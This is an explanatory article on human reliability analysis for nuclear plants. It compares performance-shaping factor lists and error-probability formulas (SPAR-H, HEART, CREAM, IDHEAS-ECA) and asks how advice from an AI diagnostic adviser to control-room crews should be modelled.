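# Performance-shaping factors in human reliability analysis, and whether AI advisers need factors of their own

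## What human reliability analysis estimates, and what an AI adviser changes

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies ways people can fail at a task and estimates how likely each failure is. It is best known for its use in nuclear power, where the estimates feed into larger models of how a plant could have an accident. An analyst usually starts with a basic error rate for the type of task, then adjusts it for performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are the conditions people work under, such as available time, stress, training and display quality. Some methods still in use date from the 1980s, long before a control-room crew could expect a diagnosis from an AI system, and specialists disagree about whether the old factors can account for AI advice.

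"Error" is a technical word in this field and carries less blame than it does in ordinary speech. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines human error as any action, or failure to act, that exceeds some limit of acceptability, excluding malevolent behaviour. Boring (2012) writes in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* that human reliability analysis generally treats error as the result of context and circumstance, not personal shortcomings. This assumption is the reason for using performance-shaping factors.

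### How people enter an accident model

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of how equipment failures and human failures combine into accidents, with a probability for each. Outside the United States it is usually called probabilistic safety assessment. Analysts build one to find out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

For a reactor, analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, that disturbs normal operation and requires a successful response. The model then branches wherever a function can succeed or fail, such as a pump starting or the operators opening a valve. Each path through the branches is an accident sequence. Some sequences end with the plant safe and others with damage to the reactor core. The summed frequency of the damaging sequences is one of the main results.

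Engineers can usually get the failure probability for a pump's branch point from what they know about pumps, but if the branch point stands for something the operators must do, the probability has to come from HRA. PRA analysts call a failure at such a point a human failure event, meaning a human failure that appears as a separate event in the model. Many errors are not human failure events. An operator who misreads a gauge and corrects the mistake a minute later has made an error, but analysts include an event in the model only if nobody corrects the error and the plant loses a component, system or function because of it.

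Human failure events are either errors of omission, in which someone fails to do what the system requires, or errors of commission, in which someone does it incorrectly or does something extra that causes harm. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, describe the human failure event as the point that typically connects probabilistic risk assessment and human reliability analysis. An AI adviser's effect on the people in a control room therefore changes the calculated risk only if the analyst changes the probability of some human failure event or changes which events the model contains.

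The human error probability (HEP) attached to the event is the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task under stated conditions. An HEP of 0.01 means that comparable crews would fail about once in 100 attempts at the task under those conditions. It isn't a judgment of any particular operator. It also isn't a rate per hour or per year, though NRC staff note that people often confuse probability with frequency. Suppose, with an invented figure, that an initiating event has a frequency of once in 100 years of reactor operation. If the crew's HEP for the necessary response is 0.01, the event followed by that failure has a frequency of about once in 10,000 years of operation.

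An error probability of 0.01 is fairly high for a skilled task by the standards of the field. Boring gives a range from 0.00001, for very reliable performance, to 1.0, for certain failure, with typical starting values for skilled actions between 0.001 and 0.01.

### Diagnosing a leaking steam generator tube

In a pressurized water reactor, hot water from the core runs through thousands of thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. It boils separate water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube ruptures, radioactive water leaks into the steam side. The crew then has to recognise what has happened, work out which generator is leaking and isolate it.

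*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2016) reports how fourteen crews handled this task in a simulator. In the simpler version, the plant was at full power when a tube ruptured. Radiation alarms on the steam side came almost at once, along with abnormal water levels in the generator and a falling level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's coolant under pressure. By the study's criteria, one of the fourteen crews failed to identify and isolate the ruptured generator.

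The harder version began with the same fault plus a broken steam line. The reactor shut down automatically, the main steam isolation valves closed as designed, and the steam-side radiation indications failed without the crews knowing. This time seven of the fourteen crews failed.

The tube rupture and the job were the same in both versions, but the crews had different evidence and different amounts of other trouble competing for their attention. HRA methods are meant to capture this sort of difference in two steps. The analyst first takes a nominal error probability, which a method assigns to a type of task before accounting for conditions. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) sets out a widely used method that separates failures of diagnosis from failures of action, since working out that a tube has ruptured is a different task from closing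 the right valves afterwards.

Then the analyst rates the performance-shaping factors, such as how much time the crew has, whether they have practised this fault, and whether the displays show what they need to see. Missing radiation readings would raise the estimated error probability, probably under interface quality or task complexity. Regular simulator training on tube ruptures would lower it. Each rating corresponds to a multiplier that is applied to the error probability. NRC guidance for the agency's own risk analysts follows this order (classify the event, rate the factors, calculate the adjusted probability) and then adds an allowance for dependence, the possibility that failing at one task makes failure at the next more likely.

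Liao and colleagues warn against reading the simulator results, one in fourteen for the easy case and one in two for the hard one, directly as error probabilities. Their success criteria were in several cases stricter than a PRA would normally use, and some crews that missed a criterion went on to complete the task and bring the plant under control. The harder scenarios were plausible but rare. Fourteen crews are also very few for estimating error probabilities. If the true error probability were 0.01, a group of fourteen would show no failures about 87% of the time, and if it were 0.001, nearly 99% of the time. An analyst therefore can't tell from a clean record which of the two probabilities is right, although they differ by a factor of ten. This is a large part of why HRA relies on expert judgement.

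### From weapons assembly to reactor regulation

The approach goes back to Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a Human Factors Society symposium in November 1962. Boring calls THERP the first formal method for HRA. For the rest of the decade, Swain and his colleagues collected performance data for a "human error rate bank", mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.

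The move to nuclear power started around 1969, when Swain discussed the idea with Jens Rasmussen of the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. A large federal study of reactor accidents applied THERP to power plants in 1975. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to demands for safety decisions that took account of calculated risk. Swain and Henry Guttmann published the full THERP handbook in 1983.

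THERP already had most of the vocabulary above, including human failure events, nominal probabilities, performance-shaping factors and dependence. Later developers have mostly refined THERP or tried to fix what they saw as its faults, and a 2009 review that Boring cites counted 39 distinct methods. Boring notes in *The Diamond Anniversary of THERP* (2022) that researchers still benchmark newer methods against the original method. Swain told Boring in 2008 that the handbook's data tables "were not written in stone", and that he was disappointed nobody had done the research to firm them up.

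The NRC still uses HRA heavily. Its staff apply PRA when they review certain requests to amend a plant's licence, and *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the agency's newer HRA method for such work. Analysts have also used HRA in the oil industry, road vehicles and air traffic control. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports its use in aviation and healthcare as well.

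This kind of problem also arose when plants began to replace analogue panels with screens. *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* (Boring, 2014) pointed out that the existing methods gave no guidance on digital interfaces, even though these were becoming ubiquitous in nuclear operations. Analysts still went on using the old numbers. According to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024), people have applied THERP across many industries and to equipment that no control room had in 1983. This record of use alone doesn't show whether the framework is robust or whether analysts will stretch a method well past the conditions it was made for.

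### What counts as an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a diagnosis or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. In the tube rupture case, it might be a program that reads the plant's sensors, tells the crew that a tube in generator B has ruptured, and recommends isolating that generator.

An AI adviser differs from automation that acts by itself. In the harder scenario, the steam isolation valves closed without anyone deciding to close them. Had they stuck open, a PRA would have recorded an equipment failure, and the human task would have been to notice and step in. An adviser's output can help or harm the plant only if somebody acts on it, so its effects fall within HRA.

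The boundary between AI that supports decisions and AI that performs tasks is not always clear. Skogstad and colleagues discuss both, and they sort systems by where the human stands in relation to the decision. Between a person who makes every decision and a system that runs alone, some systems handle routine cases and refer only the exceptions to a human. Skogstad and colleagues also worry that as operators rely on a system more and understand it less, people who are supposed to be deciding will in effect stop doing so. This is a forecast based on their experience and on interviews, and they do not measure how often it happens. It suggests that an analyst can't rely on a design document alone to establish that the operator keeps the decision.

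Xiao and colleagues also survey AI systems that monitor operators for fatigue or overload, and AI tools that help analysts carry out the HRA itself. Neither meets the definition of an adviser unless it tells the person doing the task what is wrong or what to do.

### Four ways advice can turn out

Suppose the adviser names generator B. It may be right or wrong, and the crew may follow it or override it.

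If the advice is right and the crew follows it, they isolate the ruptured generator, perhaps sooner than they would have alone. If it is right and they override it, reactor water keeps leaking while they look elsewhere. If it is wrong and they follow it, they isolate a sound generator and leave the ruptured one connected, so the adviser's error becomes theirs. If it is wrong and they override it, they catch the mistake, but they may have lost time and still have to find the ruptured generator.

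The kind of wrong advice also affects the type of error. A crew that accepts a false "no rupture" will probably commit an error of omission, because they won't isolate anything, while a crew that accepts advice naming the wrong generator commits an error of commission.

Months of smooth operation may reveal very little about how a crew would handle bad advice. While the AI adviser is right, a crew that checks its advice against the instruments will look much the same as a crew that accepts it on sight. The difference shows only when the adviser is wrong, which is rare if the adviser is good.

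A sceptic could reply that none of this is new, because instruments could always mislead, as the failed radiation indications did in the simulator, and analysts already have factors for poor displays, complex situations and inadequate training. The counterargument is that a faulty gauge corrupts the evidence for a diagnosis, whereas an adviser supplies the diagnosis itself, which is the step whose failure the analyst is trying to estimate.

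Advice from an AI may change human error in a way the standard factors miss. If it does, an analyst could add a new factor, or could instead include the wrong advice in the PRA as a separate event and estimate how likely the crew is to follow it.

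## The standard lists of performance-shaping factors

The methods don't share a list of factors, so an analyst has to pick one before checking whether the standard factors already cover AI advice. SPAR-H has eight factors, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) has nine, IDHEAS-ECA has 20, and the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) has 38. The lists have more in common than you would expect from these numbers, because one broad factor in SPAR-H often covers several narrow ones from a longer list.

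### What each list covers

The SPAR-H factors cover roughly the following:

- Available time: how long the crew has to diagnose an abnormal event and act on it.
- Stress: mental stress, excessive workload, and physical stressors such as heat, noise and radiation.
- Complexity: how hard the task is in the circumstances, for instance when the crew has to move between several procedures.
- Experience and training: years of experience, whether the crew has trained on this type of accident and how long ago, and whether the scenario is new to them.
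- Procedures: whether written instructions exist for the task, and whether they are complete, correct and clear.
- Ergonomics and human-machine interface: displays, controls, instruments, layout and tools.
- Fitness for duty: fatigue, illness, drug use, personal problems, distraction and overconfidence.
- Work processes: planning, communication, supervision, safety culture and management, including conflict between departments and trouble with the regulator.

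The analyst chooses a level for each factor. For experience and training, "low" means less than six months, "nominal" means more than six months, and "high" means extensive practice across many scenarios. An analyst who doesn't know enough to choose can mark the information as insufficient, which leaves the error probability unchanged.

HEART is much more fine-grained, with 38 "error-producing conditions" that each describe something wrong with the situation. J. Williams presented it in 1986 as a general method, not one specifically for nuclear plants. Baweja, Coles and colleagues report in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023) that the conditions are listed in order of strength. Unfamiliarity with the situation comes first, followed by shortage of time, a low signal-to-noise ratio (the important signal is hard to pick out from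 everything else), controls that make it too easy to suppress information, and displays that people can't readily take in. Further down, Williams listed operator inexperience, a lack of independent checking, unreliable instruments, low morale and disrupted sleep. The conditions at the bottom barely change the estimated probability of error.

Erik Hollnagel's CREAM, published in 1998, has nine factors, called common performance conditions: the adequacy of the organisation, working conditions, the interface and operational support, the availability of procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, training and experience, and the quality of crew collaboration. Time of day covers the effects of the body clock, which SPAR-H includes under fitness for duty. CREAM also has rules for conditions that affect each other. For example, organisation, interface, available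 time, time of day and training all affect working conditions. If four of those five are making performance worse, the analyst adjusts the rating for working conditions in the same direction.

Xing and colleagues sort the 20 factors of IDHEAS-ECA into four groups. The environment and situation group has five: whether people can get to the workplace and stay there, visibility, noise, temperature and humidity, and resistance to movement, such as protective clothing or a slippery floor. The system group has three: the human-system interface, equipment and tools, and the transparency of the plant's systems and controls, meaning whether staff understand the design logic well enough to follow what the systems do in unusual conditions.

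The personnel group consists of staffing, procedures, training, teamwork and organisational factors, and work processes. The task group is the largest, with seven factors: the availability and reliability of information, familiarity with the scenario, multitasking and interruption, task complexity, mental fatigue, time pressure and stress, and physical demands. Information, familiarity and complexity set the starting probability, which the other 17 factors adjust.

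Analysts using IDHEAS-ECA assess a factor like "interface" by looking for particular attributes, such as whether an indicator stands out enough for someone to notice it, rather than giving the factor a single grade. Unlike SPAR-H, the method separately calculates the chance that the crew will need more time than they have. It uses the time factor only for the crew's sense of urgency, which may not match the time available.

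The table below lines up the four lists. The matches are approximate, and the HEART column gives only examples.

| Influence | SPAR-H | HEART | CREAM | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Available time | Shortage of time | Available time | Time pressure and stress; separate time calculation |
| Stress | Stress | Emotional stress | No separate factor | Time pressure and stress |
| Task demands | Complexity | Information overload | Number of simultaneous goals | Task complexity; multitasking, interruption and distraction |
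| Training | Experience and training | Inexperience | Training and experience | Training |
| Novelty | Under experience and training | Unfamiliarity | No separate factor | Scenario familiarity |
| Procedures | Procedures | Poor information from procedures | Procedures and plans | Procedures, guidelines and instructions |
| Interface | Ergonomics and interface | Displays that are hard to take in | Interface and operational support | Human-system interface; system transparency |
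| Quality of evidence | Under ergonomics and interface | Low signal-to-noise ratio; unreliable instruments | Under interface and operational support | Information availability and reliability |
| Fatigue and health | Fitness for duty | Disrupted sleep; ill health | Time of day | Mental fatigue; staffing |
| Team and organisation | Work processes | Unclear responsibilities; low morale | Organisation; crew collaboration | Teamwork and organisational factors; work processes; staffing |
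| Surroundings | Under stress | Hostile environment | Working conditions | Five environment factors |

Time, task demands, training, procedures, the interface, fatigue and the organisation appear in all four lists. The lists differ mainly in how finely they divide these factors. Boring (2010) made a similar comparison in *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?*, using 15 factors from the NRC's guide to good practice. SPAR-H's eight factors covered 14 of the 15, and the remaining one was more a general principle than a factor. SPAR-H's single ergonomics factor covered five of the guide's factors, including instrumentation, special tools and access to equipment.

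Boring takes this to mean that an analyst can generally assign most conditions to a factor on any of the lists, even if the fit is loose. This gives some support to the view that the existing lists are enough, but broad factors make coverage easy to claim. Almost any organisational problem can go under "work processes", and putting it there doesn't show that the rating will reflect how much the problem matters.

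### How developers chose their factors

Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods and asked where the factors had come from. SPAR-H's developers started with a model of how people process information and asked what could interfere with that processing in a nuclear plant. HEART came from a review of experiments on response time, learning and memory, in which the same causes of failure kept appearing. According to the CREAM interview, factors in the field had not been chosen "in any systematic way". CREAM was meant to use a manageable number of conditions that explain what people do.

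IDHEAS-ECA drew on the widest range of sources. Its developers wanted to cover every factor in the methods they reviewed, in the research literature and in databases of nuclear events, which helps explain why the list is long. They also used a review by Whaley, Xing and colleagues, who had searched psychology and human-factors research for a technical basis for HRA.

All of this required judgement about which laboratory findings applied to a control room and which belonged together. Many developers later checked their lists against data or with analysts, but only one told Baweja and colleagues that such checks had driven the selection from the start.

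The interviews suggest some reasons why no list has become standard. The developers had different theories and research available to them, and they built their methods for different jobs. Vague definitions make it hard to tell whether similarly named factors in two methods mean the same thing. Most of the developers were not strongly attached to their own factors. They generally agreed that only a few factors significantly affect any one action, although these vary with the situation. If they are right, analysts using different lists may often rate much the same things, and nobody has a pressing reason to give up a familiar method.

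### How many factors are enough

The number of factors varies even more widely across all methods than across these four. Boring notes that some early methods estimated error from time alone, while some later ones have 50 factors or more. Lists also tend to grow. SPAR-H went from six factors to eight during its development, and some people have recommended a ninth.

William Galyean of Idaho National Laboratory argued in 2006 that this was the wrong direction and that three factors were enough: the individual, the organisation and the environment. His main worry was double counting, which means counting the same influence on error twice because two factors describe it. Suppose a crew has only a few minutes to isolate a leaking steam generator. An analyst might give them a bad rating for available time, then another for stress because they feel rushed. If the time pressure affects the crew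 in only one way, the estimated error probability will be too high.

This mistake is easy to make with SPAR-H. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, point out that the SPAR-H manual puts time pressure under the stress factor, while under a later guideline it can be included in available time.

Boring looked for signs of overlap in SPAR-H analyses of 82 incident reports from US plants, which contained 651 subtasks. He calculated the correlation between the ratings for each pair of factors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always rise together. For diagnosis, the correlation was 0.67 between available time and stress, 0.55 between experience/training and work processes, and 0.44 between ergonomics and fitness for duty. For actions, time and stress again had the highest correlation, 0.50. Very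 small correlations can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so Boring discussed only those above 0.20.

Boring saw two clusters in the results. One contained time, stress, complexity, training and fitness for duty, and the other contained procedures, ergonomics and work processes. He thought this gave Galyean's three categories some support, though he warned that labelling clusters is subjective. The clusters fit the data for actions better than for diagnosis. For example, training and work processes fall into different clusters, although they had the second-highest correlation in the diagnosis table.

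Boring calls the evidence of overlap conclusive. This seems fair for the ratings, but the correlations don't show why the ratings move together. The definitions may overlap, or a lack of time may cause stress. An analyst working from a report with little detail may also have inferred one rating from the other. Boring cautions that the plants wrote the reports and didn't have to describe human performance in detail. All the subtasks came from incidents, so the pattern may be different in ordinary work.

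Boring takes a position between Galyean and the makers of long lists, because he thinks the right number of factors depends on the job. A few factors are generally enough for a rough estimate of which human failures deserve a closer look. Someone trying to work out how people might fail, or how to improve a control room, needs more. For example, telling a designer that a new control room worsens the "environment" gives little guidance on how to fix it. But Boring thinks a longer list makes the estimate more accurate only if good data support the extra factors.

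### What a well-formed list requires

Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, distinguishes between factors that have distinct definitions and factors that are independent, which helps in interpreting Boring's correlations. Two factors have distinct definitions if an analyst can always tell which of them an observation belongs to, and they are independent if neither influences the other. Groth requires distinct definitions but not independence, which she thinks human behaviour rarely allows. For example, a company's training programme affects an operator's knowledge, but an analyst can still tell the two apart because operators who take the same course remember different parts of it.

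Groth learned how much definitions matter by working with 158 human errors from 29 events at nuclear plants. Most came from an NRC database in which analysts chose from more than 250 detailed descriptions, grouped under 11 factors. The descriptions included inadequate supervision, under work processes, and a supervisor too involved in the work to oversee it properly, under team dynamics. When analysts ticked both for the same lapse, the two factors would appear related even if the duplicate entry was their only connection.

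Some descriptions were also special cases of others. An analyst who found poor simulator training could tick "simulator training" alone or "training" as well, and analysts might differ in which they chose. When Groth reorganised the descriptions into a new hierarchy, about 40% could have gone under more than one factor, and she had to read the analysts' comments to place them.

Defining a factor clearly doesn't help much if analysts can't tell what level to assign it. Groth notes that anyone can see whether a screwdriver is on the table, but not how complex a problem seems to the person facing it or how much that person cares about safety. An analyst has to judge these factors from visible signs, such as the number of tasks someone has to do at once or whether they follow safety rules. Groth would link each sign to the factor it indicates, but not count it as a separate factor.

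She gives the example of a maintenance worker who skips a step in a procedure and leaves a temperature sensor disconnected. An operator later sees a strange reading and wrongly shuts down a system without checking the backup sensors. Skipping the step is the maintenance worker's error, so it can't also be one of the conditions that explain that error, though it may be a sign of a poor attitude. The resulting bad reading is one of the conditions that explain the operator's error.

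A well-formed list, then, has factors with distinct definitions, as little overlap as possible, and levels that an analyst can judge from something observable. Groth also wants neutral names, such as "procedure adequacy" instead of "inadequate procedures", so that analysts can record good conditions as well as bad ones. Only one of the 158 errors in her own data included a positive rating.

The same tests would apply to a factor for AI advice. "Over-reliance on the adviser" would probably fail Groth's test, because it describes the operator's error rather than the condition that led to it. "How often the adviser has been right in this situation" would do better, if the plant keeps records of this.

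Factors can be correlated even when their definitions are distinct. Boring reports that when Groth looked for factors that tended to occur together, she found four groups, and complexity was in three of them. Because errors from the same event are related, Groth had at most 29 independent cases, and she treats the patterns as indications that need expert support. In *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022) examine how correlated factors affect the numbers used in SPAR-H.

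### How NARA and Petro-HRA revised older lists

Developers have changed established lists before. In 2004, Barry Kirwan and colleagues presented the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a version of HEART for nuclear plants. HEART did not describe some nuclear tasks well, and the NARA team also wanted to use newer data and give analysts more guidance.

The NARA team cut HEART's 38 conditions to 18. According to Baweja and colleagues' interview on NARA, the team used data from risk assessments of existing plants to identify the factors that mattered in the industry, and about 30 British assessors then agreed that the rest were "of academic interest only". The team also spent a couple of years trying to include conditions that improve performance, but gave up because they found no consistent effect.

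The assessors' agreement is decent evidence that 18 conditions are enough for the analyses they usually do. It is weaker evidence that the discarded conditions have no effect on error, since assessors who had rarely needed a condition would naturally vote to drop it. A list that experts trimmed to fit existing plants may also omit conditions that matter when the plants change.

For Petro-HRA, a Norwegian project to adapt SPAR-H for the petroleum industry, Laumann and Rasmussen reviewed the research, interviewed consultants who had used SPAR-H on petroleum installations, and read some of the resulting analyses. They thought the main problem was instead the boundaries between the factors, and their 2014 paper proposed changes to six of the eight factors.

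They would count time pressure only under available time, not under stress as well. Since nearly every other factor can also cause stress, they would narrow the stress factor to "threat stress", the fear of physical or psychological harm. For experience and training, they would consider how often the operator has practised the task instead of time in the job. They cite a 1995 meta-analysis in which measures of time served were among the weakest predictors of job performance, while the amount of experience and experience with the specific task predicted it better.

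SPAR-H also rates the quality of a procedure under procedures, but whether people use it under work processes. As a result, a missing procedure raises the estimated probability of a diagnosis error ten times as much as one the crew ignores, although the crew works without instructions in both cases. Laumann and Rasmussen would put both under procedures. They would also narrow fitness for duty to fatigue, because event reports seldom mention the other problems and companies may dislike assessing whether their staff are fit to work.

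Their strongest criticism was of work processes, which they found so loosely defined that they couldn't tell what to look for in the research. They proposed splitting it into one factor for teamwork and another for attitudes to safety and work conduct. They would drop safety culture as such, because it overlaps with other factors and its effect on an operator during an accident is unclear. They offered all this as work in progress. Their later journal article, *Suggested improvements to the definitions of Standardized Plant Analysis of Risk-Human Reliability* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2016), covers all eight factors.

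The proposals would remove several chances to count the same thing twice. By Groth's standards, though, they create a new difficulty, because ignoring a procedure is operator behaviour, and attitudes to safety are hard to observe except through such behaviour. An analyst who sees a crew skip a procedure could still count it under both factors. Laumann and Rasmussen hoped that analysts using the new definitions would agree with each other more often, but the 2014 paper doesn't test this.

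## How multipliers turn ratings into an error probability

Methods use different formulas to turn an analyst's ratings into the error probability used to calculate risk. Two analysts who agree about every condition in a control room can therefore get error probabilities several times apart if they use different methods. The effect of a new factor for AI advice would depend on both the formula and the size of the factor's multiplier.

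### The SPAR-H calculation

The analyst first decides whether the human failure event involves diagnosis, action or both. SPAR-H assigns a nominal error probability of 0.01 to diagnosis and 0.001 to action. Diagnosis means any thinking the task requires, even just deciding to act. The action value reflects slips in simple steps, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) tells analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out. Adding diagnosis to an action-only event raises its starting probability from 0.001 to about 0.011.

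The analyst then rates the eight factors, separately for each part. Each level has a multiplier, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues printed on the method's worksheets. A nominal rating has a multiplier of 1 and changes nothing. These are some of the levels that make a diagnosis error more likely:

| Factor | Level and multiplier |
|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate: 10 |
| Stress | High: 2; extreme: 5 |
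| Complexity | Moderate: 2; high: 5 |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 |
| Procedures | Available but poor: 5; incomplete: 20; not available: 50 |
| Ergonomics and interface | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50 |

Good conditions have multipliers below 1. Extra time multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 0.1, and so does a problem so obvious that it is hard to misdiagnose. A well-designed interface multiplies it by 0.5. If the crew has less time than the task requires, or the operator is unfit to do it, the error probability is set to 1 without any multiplication.

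The steps between levels are coarse. "Extra time" for a diagnosis requires, among other things, more than 30 minutes, so an estimate of 31 minutes instead of 29 can cut the calculated probability by a factor of ten. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to take such thresholds too literally. They also say analysts should depart from a nominal rating only where the condition drives performance in the case at hand. In a shorter conference paper with the same title, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) apply this even to a missing procedure, which gets a nominal rating if its absence makes no real difference to the task.

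Multiplying all the multipliers together gives M. The human error probability is then the nominal value, N, times M:

HEP = N × M

If an event involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst calculates an error probability for each and adds the two. When the sum is large, the analyst also subtracts their product, so that attempts in which both parts fail count only once. The analyst then adjusts for dependence. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence between whole human failure events the exception. It arises mainly when a crew carries a wrong idea of the situation from one task to the next, and a new cue can break the dependence.

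The last step is to apply a lower limit, which Whaley and colleagues suggest setting at 0.00001 for a single event. They point out that men aged 40 to 50 die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour. A calculated error probability of one in a million would therefore leave out a cause of failure about as likely as all the causes it included. Expansive time (0.01), an obvious diagnosis (0.1) and high training (0.5) are enough to take a calculation below the limit, since together they reduce the nominal probability of 0.01 to 0.000005.

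### Keeping the result below 1

The plain product has no upper limit. With low training (10) and misleading instruments (50), the probability of a diagnosis error would be 0.01 × 500 = 5, which is impossible. SPAR-H has a correction for this:

HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

For the same crew, the formula gives 5 / 5.99, or about 0.83. It multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 500 makes them 500 to 99, which is a probability of about 0.83. The probability stays below 1 however large the multiplier is, because odds have no upper limit.

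The published instructions differ on when to use the correction. The worksheets require it when three or more factors are negative, which would exclude this crew, who have only two. Whaley and colleagues apply it whenever the plain product would exceed 1, which covers this crew.

Both triggers can make the estimate fall as conditions get worse. Under the worksheet rule, misleading instruments (50) and high stress (2) give a probability of 1.0. Adding moderate complexity (2) makes three negative factors, so the correction applies and the estimate drops to 0.67. Under the 2011 guidance, incomplete procedures (20), high stress (2) and moderate complexity (2) give 0.80. If the stress becomes extreme (5), the plain product rises to 2.0, which the correction reduces to 0.67. Applying the correction every time would remove these jumps and barely change small estimates, with a plain product of 0.05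 becoming 0.048.

The developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed were not very worried about results above 1. The interviewee on HEART said that such a result generally points to a serious problem, and that finding the most influential factors matters more than precise numbers. CREAM's guidance is to cap the result at 1. This is reasonable if the aim is to decide what to fix. In a PRA, though, raising the error probability from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the calculated frequency of the accident sequence.

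### HEART's partial conditions

HEART also multiplies, but it lets a condition apply in part. Each error-producing condition has a maximum multiplier, E, and the analyst judges the proportion of it that applies, A, from 0 to 1:

HEP = N × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

If a condition is absent, its bracket equals 1 and has no effect. If it applies fully, the bracket equals the maximum multiplier. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives maximum multipliers of about 17 for unfamiliarity and 11 for time pressure. Suppose the nominal value is 0.01, unfamiliarity applies at 20% and time pressure at 10%. The brackets are 1 + 16 × 0.2 = 4.2 and 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so the error probability is 0.01 × 4.2 × 2 = 0.084. If both conditions applied fully, the result would be 1.87, which is not a valid probability because it exceeds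 1.

The proportion therefore has a large effect on the answer, and published descriptions of it differ. Bell and Williams describe it as how much of the condition applies when someone does the task. Baweja and colleagues describe it as essentially the likelihood that the condition exists. For a single condition, the two readings give the same average. A crew that is completely unfamiliar with the situation one time in five has an average multiplier of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 17 = 4.2. But an analyst would need evidence of how unfamiliar this crew is for the first reading, and of how often crews are unfamiliar for the second.

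A HEART factor for AI advice would need both a maximum multiplier and an assessed proportion of the maximum effect. Analysts who agreed on a maximum multiplier of 5 could still disagree about the proportion, and at 25% the factor would only double the error probability.

### How IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects first

IDHEAS-ECA adds up the effects of most factors before it multiplies anything. The analyst considers five ways in which a critical task can fail: the crew may fail to detect a cue, understand the situation, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with another team. For each one that applies, the formula is:

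P = B × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

B is the base probability, set by scenario familiarity, information and task complexity. Each w is the weight of an attribute of the other 17 factors, calculated as the error rate with that attribute divided by the error rate without it. A weight of 3 means three times as many errors, so the excess weight, w − 1, is 2. R allows for the chance that the crew catches its own mistake, and is normally 1. Xing and colleagues warn that raising it may count the same checks twice, because the data behind the base values already come from people who checked their work.

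The base probability treats familiarity, information and complexity as separate chances to fail:

B = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × (1 − P₃)

For small probabilities, this is close to addition. The analyst uses the same kind of sum to combine the different ways of failing, then the critical tasks, and finally the chance of running out of time.

To avoid double counting, analysts must first rate the three base factors, then skip any attribute of another factor that describes a difficulty they have already counted. For example, if a procedure leaves the crew to choose between several strategies, the analyst counts this under task complexity and does not also mark the procedure as requiring judgement.

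Xing and colleagues use no weights below 1. Good conditions can only remove or soften bad ones, as when training on a particular accident means the scenario no longer counts as unfamiliar. With SPAR-H's favourable multipliers, the formula could give a negative error probability, because expansive time (0.01) and an obvious diagnosis (0.1) would contribute −0.99 and −0.9.

Adding also doesn't guarantee a result below 1. When Baweja and colleagues simulated the IDHEAS formula, the result exceeded 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, depending on the type of failure. They thought the formula might need modifying for severe cases.

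An older method, the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), also uses addition. Experts rate each factor, weight the ratings by importance and add them up to get an index. SLIM then converts the index to a probability through a logarithm, so each point added to the index multiplies the error probability by a fixed amount. Baweja and colleagues class SLIM as additive, which is true only of the index.

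### One diagnosis under three rules

Suppose a crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking. They are under high stress and the diagnosis is moderately complex. The interface is poor because they can't see an important reading from where they are working. On the SPAR-H worksheets, these levels have multipliers of 2, 2 and 10. The other factors are nominal.

- Plain product: 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 0.40
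- Corrected SPAR-H rule: 0.40 / (0.01 × 39 + 1) = 0.29
- Additive rule: 0.01 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.12

Putting SPAR-H values into the additive rule is only an illustration, because IDHEAS-ECA has its own base probabilities and weights and treats complexity as part of the base. A real IDHEAS-ECA analysis of this crew could give a very different number.

All three calculations use the same crew and ratings, but the highest error probability is more than three times the lowest. If a tube ruptures once in 100 years of operation, the plain product implies a rupture followed by a failed diagnosis about once in 250 years, while the additive rule implies about once in 830 years. Most methods multiply, although the limited experimental evidence leans towards adding.

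The result is also sensitive to the choice of level. If the reading were wrong instead of hard to see, the interface would be rated missing or misleading, which has a multiplier of 50, and the plain product would be 2.0.

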